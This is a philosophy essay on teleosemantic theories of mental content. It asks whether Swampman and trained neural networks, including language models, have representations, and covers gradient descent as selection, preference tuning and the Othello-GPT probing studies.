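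If we don't hold the actual circumstances fixed, we have to ask what would happen under standard conditions. For the sugar cube, these exclude being wrapped in plastic film. For an animal's visual system, they must include light, intact eyes, and muscles that respond properly to the brain. Hundertmark argues that conditions are standard when everything works as designed. In biology, design depends on past selection, so the theory is historical.

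Nanay could answer the zoo example by saying that a world in which the animal is free is close enough to count, though this again depends on how we decide which worlds are close. The other half of the dilemma is less convincing, because Hundertmark shows that these theories need standard conditions and that design would be a natural source for them, but not that design is the only possible source. Perhaps the standard conditions are those in which a living thing can maintain itself.

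### Organizational functions

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed an account of functions in 2009 that relies on this idea. A part has an organizational function in a system if and only if

1. the part contributes to maintaining the system's organization,
2. that organization in turn produces and maintains the part, and
3. different parts of the system contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

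A heart keeps blood moving to the body's cells, and the body keeps the heart alive. The third condition excludes things like a candle flame, which has no parts with separate jobs, even though its heat keeps it burning by melting wax and drawing in fresh air.

This account resembles Wright's formula, since the heart is still there partly because of what it does. But it explains the heart's presence by that heart's own effects rather than those of ancestral hearts. We can get from functions to content by adding a rule like Millikan's or Papineau's. A signal then represents the condition under which the response to it helps keep the creature alive.

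Swampman's body didn't produce its heart, so at the first moment its heart doesn't fully meet the second condition. But its body begins to maintain the heart within a few beats. So the theory needs some history, though it can be very short.

Organizational theories have more trouble explaining reproductive functions. Sperm do nothing to keep a male alive, so defenders treat parents and offspring as parts of one longer-lived system that maintains itself. Malfunction is also a problem, because a stopped heart contributes nothing and so, by the first condition, seems to have no function. A defender could say that hearts of its type usually contribute, but Swampman is the only one of its type, unless we count it as human because it resembles us.

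The mole network fails the first condition. The hospital's electricity supply and technicians keep the network running, and nothing inside the network helps them. Someone might reply that the network belongs to a larger system that does maintain itself, because the network's results bring in patients, who pay the hospital, which pays for the computer. But the hospital keeps the network because people believe it works, so this explanation already relies on states with content.

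These theories make it easier to attribute content to Swampman, but harder to attribute it to machines. On a historical theory, the network's past might have given it functions. Success semantics instead requires desires, Nanay's account requires the possibility of offspring, and organizational functions require a body to keep alive. The network has none of these, whereas Swampman has a body, could have offspring, and at least seems to have desires.

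### Past optimization and present structure

The network does better on a proposal from an online forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*. (The paper with nearly the same title that describes the Elvis-shaped blob is a different work.) The post's author, Abram, starts from the idea that a thing's meaning is whatever something has optimized it to reflect, and points out that "optimized" can mean two things:

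- A thing is **historically optimized** if some process in its past, such as natural selection or training, optimized it.
- A thing is **structurally optimized** if we can predict many of its features by assuming that it serves some purpose well.

If we assume that Swampman's eyes are good for seeing, we can predict that they have clear lenses that focus light on the retina. Swampman is therefore structurally optimized but not historically optimized. The same would be true of a file of random numbers that happened to match the mole network's settings exactly. If structure is enough for content, the trained network and its accidental copy represent the same things, but if history is required, only the trained network can represent anything.

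If meaning depends on structure, too many things count as meaningful. Atoms in a cloud of gas take up a vast number of arrangements, and somewhere in the universe some of them may briefly spell "1+1=2". We wouldn't normally expect gas to form a true equation, but assuming that it does predicts the arrangement of that patch at that moment very well. Abram concludes that we can choose either sense of "meaningful". Those who want to count Swampman's thoughts as meaningful can rely on structure, if they are willing to count the gas as meaningful too.

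James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, tries to avoid that result by requiring a producer and a consumer with the right causal roles. Swampman's brain has both, but the gas has neither. Diacoumis admits, however, that without history it may be unclear which of several possible consumers a state is for.

We also need to know what makes something structurally optimized. If it is only that we find it useful to describe the thing that way, its content depends on us. We could reply that it is an objective matter how well an assumption about what a thing is optimized for predicts its features, but we would still need a reason to test one assumption rather than another. A heart's structure is good for pumping blood, and it is also good for feeding a crocodile. We ordinarily dismiss the second function because it has nothing to do with why hearts exist, and that is an appeal to history.

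### Schulte's objection to the comparison with water

The trouble with these rivals doesn't show that history belongs in a theory of content. Papineau wrote in 2001 that Swampman is "not even the start of an objection", because the link between belief and selection is a discovery like the link between water and H₂O. In 2020 Peter Schulte argued that the comparison fails:

1. To find out what something is, it isn't enough to find a property that goes with it. Water is also the liquid that covers 71 percent of the earth's surface, but that isn't what water is.
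2. Being made of H₂O is what water is because it explains the features by which we recognize water, such as being liquid at room temperature.
3. According to the usual defense of teleosemantics, we recognize beliefs by their causal roles. The belief that it is raining, for example, makes people take umbrellas.
4. A state's selection history doesn't explain why it now has these effects. Its physical makeup explains that, and Swampman's states have the same makeup.

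If this is right, a history of selection is no more part of what makes something a belief than covering 71 percent of the earth is part of what makes something water. Even if selection explains why our brains have their makeup, it need not explain what belief is, just as explaining how water got into a lake doesn't explain what water is.

Schulte, who wasn't trying to refute teleosemantics, recommended that its defenders add a point to step 3: we also think of a true belief as meeting a standard and a false one as falling short of it, and a history of selection can explain that standard.

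Papineau doubts this helps. If the standard implies that we really ought to believe what is true, selection can't explain it. Evolution may have designed our knuckles for hitting, but it doesn't follow that we ought to hit anyone. If the standard is only a way of sorting beliefs into correct and incorrect, success semantics already provides one without appealing to history. If the standard is that our minds were designed to form true beliefs, opponents who think Swampman has beliefs will deny that this is part of our ordinary idea of belief.

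### Papineau's reply from natural kinds

Papineau replied in 2022 that Schulte is wrong about what an essence has to explain. A natural kind is a group whose members share many properties. Horses, for example, have manes and uncloven hooves, and neither feature causes the other. When features regularly occur together without causing one another, they must have a common cause. Papineau takes a kind's essence to be the single property that explains why the features go together across all the kind's members, but it doesn't have to explain how each member comes to have them.

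In the case of water, the same property happens to explain both why a sample has its features and why all samples share them. For other kinds, the two explanations differ. The ink on the pages of one copy of *Moby Dick* explains why that copy contains those words, but all the copies match because people copied them from the same original. Papineau argues that species are like these copies. Michael Devitt holds that a species has an essence in its members' genes. A tiger's genes do explain why it grows stripes and claws, but it takes common ancestry to explain why the genes for stripes and the genes for claws go together in tiger after tiger.

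Common ancestry isn't always the explanation. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have keen senses and wide mouths and can swoop, but they didn't inherit these features from a common ancestor. They have them because each lineage came under similar selective pressure to catch insects in the air. Papineau calls such a group a functional kind and argues that animal representation is one too. Representational systems tend to share five features:

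- One part produces states that correlate with conditions in the world, and another part responds in ways that suit those conditions.
- There is a range of states for a range of conditions, such as prey in different directions.
- The system can recognize the same thing in different ways, as a monkey can recognize a leopard from various angles and in various lights.
- The system forms simpler representations, such as those of edges, on the way to more complex ones.
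- Learning adjusts both what triggers the states and how the animal responds.

Eyes and other sense organs evolved separately many times, so a common ancestor can't explain why these features occur together. Papineau thinks they do because natural selection repeatedly favored animals that could better fit their behavior to their circumstances. He concludes that this history is the essence of representation, and therefore that Swampman doesn't represent anything.

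The reply succeeds against Schulte's general assumption that a kind we recognize by its present behavior must have an essence in its present makeup. It is less clear that Papineau has found the right essence. On his view, a bird created by lightning could spend its life catching insects in flight without being an aerial insectivore, though most of us would say that this behavior is enough to make it one.

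Machines raise a more serious difficulty. Artificial networks trained to recognize images also have a range of internal states, identify things from different angles, and often detect edges before shapes. If Papineau's features also occur together in machines, natural selection on animals can't be the common cause in every case. He could deny that the machines belong to the kind or widen its essence to include training, but he can't dismiss them as he dismisses Swampman, because they are real.

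### Taking history out of an explanation

Using Swampman as a counterexample requires assuming that it has representations, which defenders of teleosemantics deny. Richmond agrees that we can't assume this, but argues that we can still learn something about cognitive science from Swampman. Richmond uses it as an "illustration", in which we leave out one feature of a situation to see whether a certain kind of explanation still works.

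In Richmond's simplest example, a physics student hears that quantum mechanics refers to observers and concludes that quantum effects depend on consciousness. To correct the student, we can imagine a universe without conscious beings, where a physics laboratory appears by chance and an experiment begins. Quantum mechanics would explain the result just as well as it does in ours, so its explanations don't depend on consciousness. The argument works even if no such universe is possible.

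Suppose one group of neuroscientists studies Davidson and another studies Swampman, without knowing which of the two they have. Both groups use representations to explain how their subject remembers things and finds its way around. Richmond can't see any way in which the group studying Swampman would do worse. Their models would predict his behavior just as accurately and be as useful to a doctor. So these explanations don't depend on a history of selection. Defenders of teleosemantics generally agree that we should define a scientific kind by what its explanations require. By that standard, they shouldn't define representation by its history.

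Richmond compares this method with ablation studies, in which researchers study animals or people who have lost part of the brain. Damage to one region of the cortex can leave people unable to recognize objects but still able to reach for and grasp them. Researchers conclude that intact people don't need that region for grasping, and they can do so without assuming that a damaged brain is an intact one. Likewise, researchers learn what makes a frog snap by showing it cardboard shapes, and this method is accepted even though cardboard isn't prey.

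Such experiments can mislead if something else compensates for the missing part. In one study of depth perception, removing the cues that depend on having two eyes seemed to make no difference, but the participants were using other cues that the researchers had introduced by accident. Richmond finds nothing that could plausibly compensate for Swampman's missing history in the same way, especially since the laboratories don't know who their subjects are.

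But the laboratories' ignorance may make up for Swampman's missing history. The second laboratory thinks its subject is an ordinary human. When Swampman calls an elm a beech, the researchers record a mistake because they assume that its word "beech" and the state behind it are about beeches. They are relying on a history that they wrongly believe Swampman has. Richmond would say that they could find the same patterns in its behavior without this belief. That may be true of what Swampman does and which parts of its brain are responsible, but it is less obvious that they could conclude that Swampman made a mistake.

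Removing part of a brain also differs from removing its history. We have to find out whether a damaged brain can still guide a hand, but we already know that Swampman will behave as Davidson would, because the two are physically identical by stipulation. And something's origin can be part of what it is without affecting what it does now. A hollow made in the sand by the wind isn't a footprint, even if it looks exactly like one and we can explain how it fills with water just as well as if someone had stepped there.

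Richmond answers that footprints interest us because they tell us who walked by, so their origin matters, but cognitive scientists use representations to explain what a creature can do now. To resist this argument, a defender of teleosemantics needs an explanation that cognitive scientists actually give and that would fail without a history of selection. One candidate is Papineau's account of why the features of representation go together in so many species. In reply to a similar suggestion about generalizing across species, Richmond says that such generalization is only one of cognitive science's aims and that kinds defined without history might serve it equally well.

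The explanation of error is a better candidate. If the second laboratory learned where Swampman came from, its researchers could still describe how Swampman sorts trees and predict what it would say about the next one. But to keep calling some of its answers wrong, they would need a standard that doesn't come from its past. They might base that standard on what would satisfy Swampman's desires or keep it alive, but Swampman may not care which tree is which, and its survival is unlikely to depend on telling them apart.

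## Whether training a neural network is selection

Training changes the connections in an artificial neural network according to how they affect its errors. If this is a kind of selection, parts of the network can acquire functions that nobody intended, but not if it is only a kind of engineering. To decide which it is, we need to look at a single step of training.

### Gradient descent

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. The input might encode a photograph, and the output might be the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The result depends on the network's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. A large language model has billions of them. To train a network, engineers repeat three steps:

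1. Run the network on an example and measure how far its output is from the right answer. This measure is the **loss**.
2. Calculate how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly while the others stayed the same. The list of these rates is the **gradient**.
3. Change every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

In symbols, the update is

w → w − η∇L,

where w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, which controls the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give an example from a language model. If the training text contains Tolstoy's line about unhappy families and the model receives everything up to "in its own", the update makes "way" a more probable next word.

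### A detector with two weights

Suppose a simple cat detector has two inputs, "cat shape" and "grass". Each is 1 if the feature is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. The detector multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get a number z. Its probability for a cat is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With the usual loss for such a detector and a learning rate of 1, each update subtracts p from the right answer (1 for a cat, 0 for no cat) and adds the difference to the weight of every feature in the picture.

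| Picture | p before the update | Shape weight after | Grass weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 0 |
| Cat on grass | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grass, no cat | 0.622 | 0.5 | −0.122 |

After the first picture, we have no reason to say that training selected the detector for responding to shape rather than to grass. The picture contained both features, and both weights rose by the same amount for the same reason. Fodor imagined a similar case, a habitat where every small, dark, moving thing is a fly.

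The second picture separates shape from grass. The grass weight made the detector give a high probability of a cat when there was none, so the update reversed that weight's earlier rise. The shape weight kept its rise, which had come from a picture where it pushed the output toward the right answer. If the second picture had instead shown a cat-shaped cushion on a bare floor, the weights would have ended up as −0.122 for shape and 0.5 for grass. So the detector responds to shape because of how shape and grass were related to the right answers, and its history seems to favor shape as what it was selected for.

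But it takes many more than two updates to show what the detector was selected for. The second picture left the shape weight intact only because it contained no cat shape to test that weight. Another picture of a cat on grass would raise both weights again, the shape weight to 0.907 and the grass weight to 0.284. If the two pictures keep alternating, the shape weight keeps growing, while the grass weight rises and falls but drifts lower overall.

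### Changes that aren't random

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of artificial selection. On their view, weight configurations that reduce error are more likely to last, just as useful traits are in evolution, and a configuration's function is its role in reducing the loss. They grant what they call a crucial disanalogy, which is that mutations are random while gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss. They reply that this difference doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because both processes optimize something, which provides a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

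This reply is too quick, because not all optimization is selection. An engineer who designs a bridge is also optimizing something, but the bridge gets its function from the engineer's intentions. On a selected-effect theory, a thing has a function only if it is there because of what earlier things of its type did. In the example, the shape weight went from 0 to 0.5 because of a calculation of what a small increase would do, and no detector with a weight of 0.5 had to succeed first.

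I think a better reply is that the calculation explains only how a new value arises. Whether the value lasts depends on what it then does. The detector used its new grass weight on a real picture and got the picture wrong, so the weight lost its new value. Garson's definition of a function requires that an activity caused a trait's differential retention, but not that the variants arise at random.

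Engineers normally start a network with random weights, and two papers from 2025, *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* and *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, treat these weights as the variation that training acts on. Gradient descent then strengthens the patterns that help reduce error and weakens others. The second paper compares this with the loss of weaker synapses in a developing brain.

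Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, also counts gradient descent as selection and compares its directed changes with selective breeding. But the comparison is limited, because breeders direct which variants reproduce, while gradient descent directs which variants arise. An online forum post, *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, points out that a breeder has to wait for a useful variant to appear, whereas gradient descent adjusts each weight on each example.

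A mathematical result makes the difference look smaller. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, consider a single network trained by trial and error:

1. Add a small random number, with variance σ², to every weight.
2. If the loss doesn't rise, keep the change.
3. If the loss rises by ΔL, keep the change with probability e^(−βΔL), where a larger β means less tolerance for harmful changes. Otherwise go back to the old weights.

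They prove that as the random changes get smaller, the network's path approaches gradient descent with some random noise added. Averaged over many runs, it is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. So someone who thinks this kind of trial and error creates functions, but gradient descent doesn't, has to explain why two procedures that lead to the same weights on average should differ in this way. A historical theory allows for such differences, but its defenders would still need a reason why it matters whether the changes were random, and I don't see what that reason would be.

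### Evolution strategies

Some training methods do try out variants. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained language models with billions of weights this way. In each round, their program makes 30 variants of the model by adding small random numbers to all its weights, and scores each variant on a task. It then multiplies each variant's random numbers by how far that variant scored above or below the mean, and adds the average of the results to the original model's weights.

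One task was to reach a target number by doing arithmetic with given numbers, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. A model with three billion weights went from 10 percent correct to 60.5 percent. The best of the reinforcement learning methods tested for comparison, which also train on rewards, reached 32.5 percent with the same model.

In evolution strategies, "variation occurs first" (*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, 2026) and selection by reward follows, as in biological evolution. But none of the 30 variants survives, because the next model is a blend weighted toward the better ones and away from the worse. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the method as a way of approximating a gradient. Evolution strategies therefore use trials to estimate roughly what gradient descent calculates, and neither method passes on a successful variant intact, as reproduction can.

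### Is there a population?

Garson's theory also requires a population, whose members are of the same type and affect one another's prospects by using shared resources. The 30 variants nearly meet this condition. The program measures each score against the mean, so a variant has less influence on the next model if the others do better.

Gradient descent changes only one network, so the members of the population would have to be inside it. The best candidates are the patterns of weights that respond to different features, which share the error that remains to be corrected. Suppose the detector has a shape weight of 0.5 and a grass weight of −0.122, and we show it another cat on grass. The grass weight rises by 0.41. If the shape weight had been 0, the detector would have been further from the right answer, and the grass weight would have risen by 0.53. The shape weight has in effect used up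 some of the error that would have strengthened the grass weight.

Researchers call the extreme form of this effect gradient starvation. Once a network gets its examples right by using one feature, little error is left to train it on any other. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports an experiment in which researchers brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats. The network learned to sort them by brightness alone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network that had to separate two groups of points on a plane. After a slight shift in the points let a straight line separate the groups, the network learned only the horizontal difference between them and ignored the vertical one.

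This looks like competition for a limited resource, though none of these researchers was testing Garson's condition. The comparison is weakest in its claim that weights "use" the remaining error. Any animal can drink the water in a pool, but the remaining error is just the difference between an output and the right answer. If weights can use that difference, it is harder to deny that flat rocks use the shelter of a crevice.

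Arthur would drop the requirement of a population. He calls a process cumulative selection if a system's features vary, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. His model, adapted from Richard Dawkins and Neander, is a lock with 23 letter wheels and a target phrase. Finding the phrase by guessing all the letters at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years. If each correct letter stays fixed, the search takes about ten minutes and needs only one lock. Gradient descent qualifies because its updates get smaller as the network approaches a good solution, so good states last longer.

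This definition excludes weathered rocks, because weathering only filters existing variation and produces none. However, it includes a planet's reflectivity, if daisies keep it within a range that suits them, and few people would say that a planet's reflectivity can malfunction. A weight can also last because its input never occurs, in which case it does nothing. Arthur is explaining how complex things can arise, and a theory of functions would have to add the requirement that a feature lasts because of something it does.

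Other theories of content don't require a population. On Shea's account, functions can come from learning by feedback, and *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses that account to ask whether training could set a language model's standards of success. *Machine learning, functions and goals* argues that trained systems meet criteria set by Dretske because they learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. Millikan's view is the least favorable because, without copying, a weight could have only a derived function.

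### What has the function?

In the two-weight detector, each weight belongs to one feature, so it hardly matters whether we assign the function to the weight or to the response to that feature. In a large network, a single weight usually helps with many features, and its contribution depends on the other weights. A weight that helps detect edges might do nothing useful if the rest of the network were different, so it would be odd to say that it has a function of its own.

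The whole model is too large a unit for most purposes. It does have functions, since companies keep and copy the models that do well and abandon the rest. But we can't infer what its parts are for from a function like "answering people's questions", just as we can't infer what a frog's optic nerve does from what its body was selected for. Goldstein and Levinstein's description of configurations as "retained" in training doesn't fit the whole model well either, because every update replaces the configuration with a slightly different one, although a pattern within it can last through thousands of updates.

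So the best unit seems to be a group of weights that together make the network respond to some feature. The response is an activation, a temporary pattern of activity that occurs when the network processes an input. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that activations, not weights, represent things. This fits the theories of content well, because the frog's signal is also a passing event produced by a lasting mechanism.

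Finding these groups is difficult. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that we can't say what a model represents until we have identified the parts that carry content and how they contribute to its success and failure. They cite a proof that as models grow, so does the number of accidental correlations between their activations and any given property, so we can't pick out a unit just by finding activity that correlates with, say, cats. Researchers can interfere with a part and see what changes, but that shows what the part does now. To find out what it was selected for, they would also have to look at its training. Engineers can save copies of a network as it trains, so researchers can examine its earlier stages directly, which biologists can't do with a frog's ancestors.

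### Swamp LLM and Lucky Pre-Training

If training gives a network functions, does an identical network that was never trained have them too? Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) consider two such cases in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Both depend on the two stages in which engineers train a language model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In post-training, engineers adjust it using examples of instructions being followed well and people's preferences among its answers.

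In **Swamp LLM**, model M1 has gone through both stages. Engineers give a second model, M2, random weights that all happen to match M1's. M2 has never processed any training data. Given the same input, the two models calculate the same probabilities for the next token.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that M1's states can be about things in the world, independently of anyone's interpretation, and that M2's can't, for two reasons. M2's states have no causal connection with the world when M2 is created, and they have no functions, so nothing determines which of M2's outputs are successes. The first reason would soon stop applying, since M2's states would depend on what people typed, which depends on the world. The argument therefore relies on the lack of functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even brief further training would start to give M2's states functions.

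Swamp LLM is as unlikely as Swampman, but smaller versions of it are easy to make. If each weight of the cat detector is equally likely to be positive or negative, one in four random detectors will favor "cat" for shape alone and "no cat" for grass alone. We can't dismiss these detectors as unreal, but few people feel sure that a device with two weights represents anything, so the detectors are a much weaker objection to a historical theory than Swampman is.

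In **Lucky Pre-Training**, M2 goes through only pre-training, which happens to give it the same weights that M1 has after both pre-training and post-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that M2's states have whatever content pre-training can provide. The states that got their content from post-training in M1 don't have that content in M2. In M2, those states may still have the function of helping to predict text, because pre-training produced them.

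### Copied and altered weights

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the process that selected the weights matters, and the values of the weights alone do not. They don't apply this principle to what engineers routinely do to weights after training, so the verdicts below are inferences from it.

Copying is the easiest case. When a company puts a trained model on a thousand computers, each file is a copy in Millikan's sense, so it should keep the original's functions. Otherwise, almost no model in use would have functions, because people nearly always use copies. So even if a copied file is identical to the file in Swamp LLM, only the copy has functions.

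**Distillation** means training a second network, usually a smaller one, to match the outputs of the first. The second network's weights aren't copied from the first and have their own training history. That history favored agreement with the first network, including its mistakes. Suppose the first network calls foxes cats. That is an error by the standard of the first network's training, but the second network does what its own training rewarded when it repeats the error. So the second network has functions, but we can't assume they are the same as the first network's.

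Engineers can also **merge** two models by averaging their weights. A pattern that survives because both models had it can presumably keep its function. But suppose we average the cat detector with the one that would have resulted from the picture of the cushion. Both weights of the merged detector are 0.189, so it responds equally to shape and grass, which neither training history favored. This new response has no function unless something then selects it. Such selection is possible, and Qiu and colleagues mention research that uses evolutionary methods to merge language models.

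**Editing by hand** gives a weight a function that comes from the engineer's intention, as the voltmeter's does. For example, an engineer might change the detector's grass weight from −0.122 to −1 to make the detector ignore lawns. If a fault in the computer's memory made the same change, the new value would have no function, like a chameleon's skin pattern that results from a mutation. In either case, the new value could gain a selected function if it lasted through further training because it kept the loss low. After enough editing and retraining, it may be impossible in practice to tell which parts of a model owe their functions to selection, which to an engineer, and which have none.

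## What a language model's internal states could represent

A language model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". Suppose training has given one of the model's internal states the function of producing this completion. We still don't know what the state represents. It could represent that "Canberra" usually comes next in text, that people think Canberra is Australia's capital, or that Canberra is Australia's capital. As long as people believe what is true and write what they believe, all three contents fit the model's history equally well.

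### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Looking up characters would only lead you to more characters, and you would never learn what any of them stood for. Harnad thought programs that manipulate symbols were in this position, and called it the symbol grounding problem. A language model turns words into vectors, which are lists of numbers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the question still arises whether the vectors can be about anything outside language, apart from what people read into them. They call this the vector grounding problem.

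A word can be linked to other words, to a memory of how something looks, to an entry in a database, or to an understanding between two speakers. Researchers call all of these "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that none of them solves the problem, because each links one representation to others whose content also needs explaining. A solution requires a link to the thing itself. In the 2025 text of their paper, they take two conditions for such a link from teleosemantics:

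1. The internal state carries information about something in the world, through a causal chain that may be long and indirect.
2. The state has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

They don't claim that a model meeting both conditions understands anything. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

### Links that pass through other people

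Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text can't meet anything like the first condition. They imagined two English speakers on separate islands who talk by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in one speaker's place. The octopus might reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way of connecting the word with coconuts.

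Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the people who wrote a model's training text interacted with the world, and that this shaped what they wrote. Most of us know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, and our thoughts are still about uranium. A language model is one more link in the same chain of testimony, though it has only indirect connections to the world, while we also have some direct ones.

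People also talk about things that are absent, past or imaginary, as Iwan Williams points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* So the word "coconut" is poor evidence that there is a coconut nearby. This is a problem if we expect the model's states to work like a frog's signal, which is about what is in front of the frog now. It is less of a problem for general facts, because what people write about coconuts depends largely on what coconuts are like.

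Florin Cojocariu objects in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026) that having causes in the world isn't enough. If you take away the fly, the frog's detector stops firing, but a model's weights stay the same whatever happens to the things people wrote about. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their language soon changes because "outside" now means a place where they would die, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air.

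The model's advice would be bad, but this doesn't show that its states aren't about the world. A settler who had slept through the journey might say the same thing on waking, and we would call that a false belief. Cojocariu is right that the model has no live connection to its surroundings, but many human thoughts lack one too. Your thoughts about Paris, for example, don't change the moment something happens there. The first condition is fairly easy to meet. The second is harder, because a state that carries information about the world, about people and about text could have been selected for carrying any of the three.

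### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns preference tuning, a part of post-training in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. In the best-known method, engineers use these choices to train a second network that predicts what raters will like, and then train the model to score well with that network. Direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves out the second network. For each pair of answers, the loss is

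L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ),

and training lowers the average loss over all pairs. The terms mean the following:

- x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred, and y⁻ is the answer the rater rejected.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy from before this stage gives to it. Their ratio shows how far training has raised or lowered that answer.
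- β is a positive number that controls how far the model drifts from the frozen copy. The larger it is, the smaller the change that brings the loss close to zero.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the function that gave the cat detector its probability.

Suppose the frozen copy answers our question with "Canberra" 30 percent of the time and "Sydney" 60 percent of the time, and a rater prefers "Canberra". At first the model gives the same percentages as the copy, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training then reverses the model's two percentages, the ratio for "Canberra" becomes 2 and the ratio for "Sydney" becomes 1/2. With β = 1, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22.

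Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a model that has finished pre-training and can follow instructions. Judges rank its answers only by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training strengthens whatever internal states lead to the true answers. These states persist because they carry information about the world, so carrying that information becomes their function. The model can still make many mistakes. A state can have the function of tracking Australia's capital and still misrepresent it, just as an eagle call can be a false alarm.

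Real raters also look for helpful and harmless answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière think these standards depend on the world too, since whether advice helps depends on what happens when someone follows it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly argues that a model with only pre-training might have representations but no beliefs, because truth isn't part of the standard its states have to meet. Fine-tuning for truthfulness can make truth part of that standard.

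### Is post-training too marginal?

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should determine whether a model has content. Pre-training takes most of the time, money and computing power, and it produces most of the abilities that make us wonder whether models have content. Without fine-tuning, the pre-trained GPT-3 beat earlier models, including fine-tuned ones, on a range of language tasks.

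Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that having content is separate from performing impressively. Simple animals have states with content, and a complex system could do remarkable things without such states. A small amount of training can therefore introduce a new standard of correctness even if it adds little to the model's abilities.

Preference tuning may change how a model uses an internal state without changing the state itself. Suppose pre-training has already produced a state that leads to "Canberra", and preference tuning only makes later parts of the model rely on it more. On a selected-effect theory, the state can still acquire a new function, just as a penguin's flipper can acquire one while keeping most of its old structure. But the state must have lasted through preference tuning because of what it did there. A state that played no part in preference tuning gets no new function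 from it. A few thousand ratings about geography may therefore give no new function to the model's states about chemistry, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a limit of this kind.

### The argument from pre-training

Pre-training rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the model's proximate function and argue, more tentatively, that it could give some internal states a further, "ultimate" function that involves the world.

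One argument that a language model's internal states could represent the world relies on the fact that people can describe the same situation in many ways. Suppose there are 200 countries and 100 ways of asking for a country's capital. A model that memorized every question with its answer would have to store 20,000 items. A model that stored the 200 capitals and the 100 forms of question separately would need only 300, and could answer combinations that were not in its training data. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the best way to compress text about a structured subject is to keep track of the hidden causes that produced it. Training should therefore favor states that track those causes.

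The example also shows a gap in the argument. The shorter list could consist of 200 facts about countries or 200 pairs of words that go together, and both would save the same amount of space. Economy is a reason to expect something more compact than a record of every sentence, but it doesn't determine whether that record is about countries or words.

Grindrod makes this point with a sophisticated invented language whose expressions don't refer to anything. A model could presumably learn to predict text in this language very well, so success at prediction can't be enough for content about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this conclusion because, on their view, content depends both on how well the model learned the patterns in its training text and on what produced them. The patterns in Grindrod's text weren't produced by things in the world that the text is about. Someone who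 accepts a historical theory can therefore say that two models that predict equally well differ in content because their training texts had different causes.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model could acquire a standard from a single prompt. A prompt might list several color words with their red, green and blue values, then ask for the values for cyan. The right answer depends on what cyan looks like. But answering correctly doesn't make anything in the model last longer, because its weights don't change. If the model's temporary states have functions, those functions probably come from the mechanism that pre-training produced, much as a chameleon's new skin pattern gets its function from the mechanism that matches colors.

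### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for hidden causes comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on game transcripts that listed only the squares played, in order. They didn't give the model the rules or show it a board, but after training on the largest set, which contained 20 million games, it predicted legal moves almost every time.

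They then used probes to look for a representation of the board in the model's activations. A probe is a small, separate network trained to predict some fact from another network's activations, in this case whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes misclassified 1.7 percent of squares when applied to the trained model, compared with 26.2 percent for a model with random weights. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of activations, misclassified about a fifth of squares or more.

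A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different color. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Each set of predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked just as well for boards that could never occur in a legal game.

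Later that year Neel Nanda and colleagues found out why the linear probes had failed. The model represents discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of whoever is about to move, rather than as black or white. Linear probes trained on these labels read the board almost perfectly, and switching a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the model's internal state changed the predicted moves as it should.

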